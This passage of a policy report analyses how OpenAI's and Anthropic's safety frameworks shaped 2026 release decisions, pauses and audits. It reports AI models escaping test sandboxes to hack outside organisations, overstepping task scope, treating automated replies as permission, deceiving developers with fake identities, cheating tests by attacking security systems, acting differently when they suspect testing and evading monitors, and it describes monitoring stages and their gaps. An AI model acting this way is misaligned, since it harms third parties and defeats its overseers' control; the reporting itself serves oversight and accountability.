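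OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case is relevant to the February dispute because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that its internal monitoring worked after the fact and could not prevent harm. The attack shows that the danger stricter safeguards address was real within six months. It doesn't prove that applying those safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex would have prevented the attack, because the July models were newer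 and were being tested rather than helping staff write code.

In November, four private advocacy organisations also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. This claim is much broader than an allegation that a company broke a particular promise.

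### Who could settle a dispute before release

All of these cases arose after release. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI itself decided what its framework required. Its Safety Advisory Group found the misuse safeguards sufficient and supported the judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI's leadership appoints that group and can overrule it. The American and British government institutes had early access to the model and tested its abilities and OpenAI's filters, but they had no authority to interpret the framework.

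In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

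| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; a second study of monitoring is not yet settled |
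| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work comes closest to the question OpenAI left open in February. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If Apollo had done this a year earlier, outsiders would have known much more about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards, but they still would not have had an independent ruling on whether the framework required them. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but observes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

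The assessors also have much less freedom than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer would therefore find it difficult to tell an assessor in confidence that the company had misread its framework.

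OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and in many cases it approves individual members of the assessment teams. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported these limits in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Some restrictions are hard to avoid, because an outsider who can copy model weights or read every message is a security risk. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

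Apollo secured some protection for its independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material from its two reports, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

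MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. An auditor could check whether a company applied every safeguard its framework called for. An audit after a model's launch would come too late for that model, but publishing the auditor's interpretation of an ambiguous requirement would make it harder for the company to rely on the same ambiguity again.

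Auditors can't repair a weak framework, however. Gallagher argues that a company will easily pass an audit against a lenient standard it wrote itself, and proposes having an expert body set the standards under government supervision, as happens with American accounting rules. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to settle on the best standards now. A much smaller change would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had asked an outside auditor in January 2026 whether the High label required misalignment safeguards, and had published the answer, it would have had to fix the wording or build the safeguards before the launch.

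## How the Critical cyber threshold changed the development and release of GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what the High threshold requires. Critical, the threshold above it, is the only one at which OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop building a model. OpenAI first had to deal with the Critical threshold in August 2026, because of Astra, which was then unreleased.

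### The definition and the halt clause

Under the definition OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI feared that a single person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

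When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI must have safeguards during development even for models it only forecasts will reach Critical. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The halt clause is looser than it sounds. It doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standards, and it doesn't specify whether the halt covers a model's successors, or whether it starts when OpenAI suspects that a model is Critical or only when it is sure. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could develop a model further only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or below, so the rule depended on how well the safeguards worked. The halt in the 2025 version ends once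 OpenAI has specified the safeguards, although the framework separately requires them to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Nolan reported on 25 July that several experts thought the models had already reached the Critical threshold (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several zero-days.

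Johnston also gave the best counterargument, that the phrase "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than those in the July attack, such as one that gives control of the kernel, the core of an operating system. When Fortune asked whether the models met the definition, OpenAI did not answer and said it was reviewing the incident. It later called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, the first model it had designated as Critical. If the experts were right, OpenAI should have halted development of the unreleased model in July.

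On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

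OpenAI disclosed a larger interruption on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from a score. The company's largest planned run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

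On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run but still held back some smaller experimental ones. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. Without an original launch date to compare with, outsiders can't tell how much this delayed customers' access to the model.

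### The evidence that Astra had reached Critical

The strongest evidence came from tests on real software, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

In the first test, Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that broke out of a web browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In the second test, it found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, gained full control from an ordinary user account. This kernel attack was the kind of evidence that Johnston had said might be missing in July.

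Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench is less informative. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two zero-days during the test.

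Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

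OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to keep Astra at High, because the definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems and the system card describes two such targets in detail, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI deserves credit for reaching the more burdensome conclusion.

Later evidence supports that conclusion. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only an objective, which closely matches the second part of OpenAI's definition. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful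 run took Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The simulation was easier than a real attack because no security team responded to the intrusion, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than intended. The test still shows a large gap between Astra and a model that OpenAI had rated High, but not that Astra could break into any well-defended organisation.

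### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against the model carrying out attacks on its own. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to get past earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the model's resistance extended beyond the attacks it was trained on.

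A refusal rate of 91.5% still leaves an opening for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success with this probability:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure would be over 99%. But real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still faces classifiers and account checks. Four outside companies attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added defences against them.

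To test for the second danger, OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a model with no failures in such tests is not necessarily reliable in other settings. Astra may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In simulated coding work, its reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

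AISI tested Astra before the release, in a simulation and with the cyber classifiers switched off, and published much less reassuring results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. In these supply-chain attacks, the model planted malicious code in open-source projects that other programs rely on. It also created fake identities to deceive developers.

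Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack on out-of-scope targets.

These findings don't directly contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI tested for a kind of misconduct it already knew about, while AISI put the model in a different situation. AISI also cautioned that signs of a simulation might have changed Astra's behaviour, and said that OpenAI's normal safeguards should block such attacks. But if the model's good behaviour depends so much on the setting, OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring.

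OpenAI's internal monitoring works in stages. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This could interrupt a two-day attack, but it would be too slow to prevent a model from deleting a database.

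OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored inference uses, where inference means running the models rather than updating them. The percentage increase in OpenAI's total computing is smaller. For example, if OpenAI monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add about 10% to the computing power used for all inference.

OpenAI relied on monitoring as a second line of defence, but Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors partly depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When reasoning of similar length was compared, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors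 when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

### What customers were denied

At launch, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are small attacks that show that a flaw is real. The rate was 2.4% for ordinary users and 92% for users with Daybreak Blue access.

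Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would prevent some legitimate defensive work. A security engineer, for example, may need a working exploit to decide how urgently to fix a possible flaw.

However, OpenAI had already restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, which completed only 5% of the same requests for ordinary users and 90% for those with Daybreak Blue access. On this measure, the Critical designation hardly changed what the public could do. Customers whom OpenAI had not vetted missed out mainly on the gain in ability between the two models.

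The more noticeable change for ordinary users was a new monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI warned that the monitor could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding product Codex might have to review an action before continuing, while a task sent through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI published no figure for how often the monitor slowed or stopped harmless work.

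The new monitor also had gaps. It ran while the model worked, so a harmful action could happen before it intervened. It did not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, it could raise an alert but not stop the task automatically.

### The threshold and the break-in as causes

OpenAI's public statements make it possible to separate some of the effects of the threshold from those of the Hugging Face incident.

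| Measure | Cause OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Both on 18 August; the incident on 1 September |
| Holding back the largest training run | Both |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | The possibility that Astra was Critical |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and testing | The possibility that Astra was Critical |
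| Limiting advanced cyber functions to selected users | Astra's cyber capabilities |

The two-week training pause is the most prominent change and the hardest to attribute to the threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident "in order to harden our training infrastructure". The second explanation is more credible because OpenAI would look better following a plan than responding to a break-in by its own models.

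The dates also make it unlikely that the formal finding started the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause as finished on 18 August, so if it lasted a full two weeks, it began no later than 4 August. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August. However, "two weeks" may be approximate, and early test results could have influenced the decision to pause.

Some of the internal monitoring may also have been overdue. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had defended the absence of misalignment safeguards by arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston argued in July that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had such autonomy. If so, the High threshold already required part of what OpenAI did in August.

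The threshold's effect is clearest in the measures OpenAI introduced specifically for Astra. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools and explicitly linked the change to the possibility that the model was Critical. It also applied its strictest security to all work involving Astra. The incident explains why OpenAI was worried in August, but not why Astra got more protection than other models.

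After Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September and classified both as High. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, but not the new customer-facing monitor it had built for Astra. Because all three models came out within three weeks of one another and after the same break-in, the difference suggests that the classification mattered, although OpenAI might have protected its most capable model more heavily even without a formal threshold.

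The same comparison suggests that the Critical threshold had less to do with the higher refusal rate. On the cyber jailbreaks where Astra refused 91.5% of requests, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%. Both did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither is Critical. OpenAI may have developed the training methods for Astra and then reused them, but it did not reserve better refusals for Critical models.

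The break-in probably caused most of the August training pause, while the threshold probably led OpenAI to monitor and isolate Astra more strictly than it otherwise would have. The threshold may also have prolonged the delay to the largest training run, but OpenAI has not published enough to show by how much.

### Whether OpenAI followed the halt clause

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra development that did not meet its new controls. By 18 August, some training and testing of the model met them and could go ahead. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the halt should have begun and what counts as specifying a standard.

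On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped on 7 August, when it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, and resumed only after writing down a complete standard. It did not do this. On a more lenient reading, OpenAI has to stop only once it has determined that a model is Critical. It announced that determination on 1 September, after it had introduced stricter controls, so it had no reason to stop again. The framework's wording allows the lenient reading, but that reading weakens the clause considerably because OpenAI decides when to make the determination. In this case, it restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

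OpenAI published some of its requirements ten days before the large run resumed, in an 18 August post that described isolation, network controls and monitoring. But some of the paused reinforcement learning had probably resumed by that date, since OpenAI described the two-week pause as over. On 1 September, after the large run had restarted and two days before the release, OpenAI published the section setting out the safeguards required for critical capabilities.

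None of these posts sets a standard that outsiders could use to check OpenAI's work. They state aims, such as to "rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions", but mostly don't specify how well a safeguard must perform. OpenAI may have had a more detailed internal standard. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed a fuller safeguards report before the release, and the company withheld parts that could help attackers. The halt clause doesn't require publication, so a private standard could satisfy it, but outsiders would then have to trust OpenAI that the standard existed before work resumed.

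OpenAI had also expected, though not promised, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still working on a rewrite, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported, and on 1 September it judged Astra by the 2025 definition. The company had more than a year to write the missing standard, but it ended up developing its safeguards when the model that needed them already existed.

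OpenAI has a reasonable case for its approach. It disclosed the possible Critical capability within a day of reaching that conclusion, although the model was unreleased and outsiders would not otherwise have known. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. A complete halt could have prevented OpenAI from training Astra to refuse harmful requests, which is one of the safeguards a Critical model needs. That would justify an exception for safety work, but the framework doesn't contain one, and an exception would not obviously cover the large training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August.

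## Restricted, paused and cancelled releases, and what caused them

OpenAI could connect its August measures to a threshold that Astra might have reached. Several other costly decisions in 2026 had a much weaker connection to any threshold. Some followed an incident or a government order, and others depended on a chief executive's judgement. In the best-known case, the company said its framework had not required the decision.

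### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software. The partners had to agree to use it only for cybersecurity. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the same capability, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

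Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Yet safety frameworks are supposed to lead developers to withhold a model when it has a dangerous capability, as happened here.

The rest of the card supports the footnote. The RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic assessed the model against four other dangers:

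- Known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thought its classifiers and access controls kept the risk "very low but not negligible".
- New kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The model fell short of the threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. Anthropic expected the risk to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.
- Sabotage by the model itself. The risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models.
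- Automated research. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of progress into one, and had less confidence in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

On this assessment, the RSP left Anthropic free to sell Mythos Preview to anyone. The footnote is fairly credible, because in it Anthropic gives up credit it could have claimed for the RSP. But Anthropic may have had its own reason for doing so. If it had said that the RSP required the restriction, critics could have demanded the same for every later model that was good at hacking.

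Critics can take the footnote as proof that the RSP failed to control the most capable model Anthropic had built, though defenders can answer that the RSP covers the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems, and that Anthropic was right to handle a smaller danger separately. That defence is weaker for the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with the law and which, like SB 53, counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. A wave of attacks on a major operating system could plausibly cost that much. In the footnote, Anthropic denies a role only for the RSP, so the compliance framework may have had some influence, although Anthropic did not credit it either.

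The RSP did require Anthropic to publish an explanation of how Mythos Preview changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report, because the model was significantly more capable than those the report covered. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed the RSP's deadline for doing so.

Amodei later said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. The restriction probably delayed release by less than those four months, because Anthropic still had to test the early version it opened to its own staff on 24 February. The roughly two months between the April announcement and the June release are a better estimate.

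Part of the restriction also continued after June. Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. Security engineers outside that group therefore still had no access to the abilities that had worried Anthropic in April.

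Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. The partners therefore had at most about six months to repair their software before another developer had a similar model.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Customers soon lost access to Fable 5 altogether because of a US government export control directive, not a threshold or a test result. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it barred all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern.

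CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they now needed controls to establish a user's nationality.

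Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of suspension and reports that the models returned with new safeguards and changes to access. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That phrase could refer to safety, foreign policy or both.

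The Fable 5 suspension affected paying customers more than any of the voluntary decisions described here, none of which withdrew a model already in public use. The suspension is not evidence for or against the RSP, because Anthropic had to obey the directive regardless of its own policy.

The US government also reportedly asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a request the company could, at least in principle, have refused. Sol's High rating under the Preparedness Framework required safeguards, which can include restricted access. But the framework doesn't require a company to start with a small group of customers when other safeguards are good enough. If the reports are right, the government's request is the simpler explanation for the limited access. To be certain, outsiders would need to know whom OpenAI had planned to admit before officials contacted it.

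### Pauses after models broke out of tests

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It had already paused some training and begun tightening network restrictions after the Hugging Face break-in, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes, but the September incident showed that this work was unfinished.

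OpenAI faced another embarrassment in the same weeks. Its agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* presents this as background to the pause, but OpenAI linked the pause to the research model.

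OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later.

OpenAI used the pause to attack its own systems, setting teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded. They found mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. They also moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and barred internet access before training resumed.

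These results suggest that the pause had a practical effect, because OpenAI found and fixed real vulnerabilities. They are less reassuring about the safety of its systems, because OpenAI stated that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder one may exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found another weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

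In November, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Eleven days without training must have put the company at some disadvantage, but it published no figure, and it made the claim while arguing for standards that would also bind its competitors.

The Preparedness Framework may have required the pause. It requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and an escape through a configuration error is good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. But OpenAI did not say whether the research model was Critical. Almost any company would pause to look for weaknesses after a second escape in three months, so the incident is enough to explain the decision even without the framework.

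KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic also had incidents that summer: after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, and one that teaches hacking or gives the model real tools can go wrong in the same way as a test. The timing suggests that the incidents prompted both measures, and the RSP had no cyber threshold that could have done so.

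Meta's case is harder to classify because the reason it gave for delaying a model is too broad to link the delay to any threshold. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. One of those concerns may have been an incident the month before. According to KTVU, Meta's Muse model hacked another company on 5 August after a misconfiguration in a test that Irregular was running gave it access to the internet. However, Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful.

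### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. KTVU attributed the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and reported that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

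This was a failure of behaviour, and the Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure capability, so a model doesn't cross one just by exceeding its instructions. But the framework may have made the failure enough to prevent release. OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and its successor was presumably at least as capable. A Critical model needs safeguards against its own misconduct, and one that acts outside its authorised scope may lack them. On that reasoning, OpenAI could not have released GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking its own rules.

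If OpenAI reasoned this way, GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example so far of a framework preventing a release. But the company said only that it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which could mean the framework or something less formal. OpenAI was also in the middle of the September pause, and releasing a model known to exceed its authority a few weeks after an escape would have been hard to defend publicly, whatever the framework required.

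OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which had also gone beyond its task in the British AI Security Institute's simulation. The older model may be less dangerous, since its public version has cyber classifiers that the institute had switched off, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse. But withdrawing a product also costs more than postponing one, and that may have affected the decision just as much.

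The series continued after the decision. By December the institute had tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision may have left OpenAI with a gap between versions rather than a lost product.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that he might extend the delay "if we are not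 satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of one advanced model to allow more testing and stronger monitoring. Research and development continued on a smaller scale.

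The company reassigned staff as well as changing its schedule. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now transferring more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Mathur also reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Reassigning engineers takes them away from making models more capable, and it is harder to fake than a schedule change.

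Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay is significant, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The newsletter also notes that the shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines.

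The share price is weak evidence that the delay did Anthropic little financial harm. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, and investors had known about the delay for a month. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. It listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

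The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay was real. It predates the essay, and a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in a prospectus. The delay is therefore unlikely to have been entirely invented, though the prospectus doesn't verify the exact dates.

A six-week delay matters because the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

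The RSP did not impose the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", which implies a standard above the one its existing rules set. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that over the previous few months he had become convinced that companies must slow the improvement of their models, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

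The RSP's AI research threshold may nevertheless have been getting close. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) notes that the announcement followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI tools helping to speed up its research. This resembles the test Anthropic had applied to Mythos Preview, which was whether two years of progress were being compressed into one. The measures differ because a doubling can also come from more computing power or more staff. Still, if Anthropic expected to cross the threshold soon, it would have had good reason to strengthen its security before training another model.

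### Sorting the decisions by cause

| Decision | What the company held back | For how long | Main cause | Did the framework's text require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
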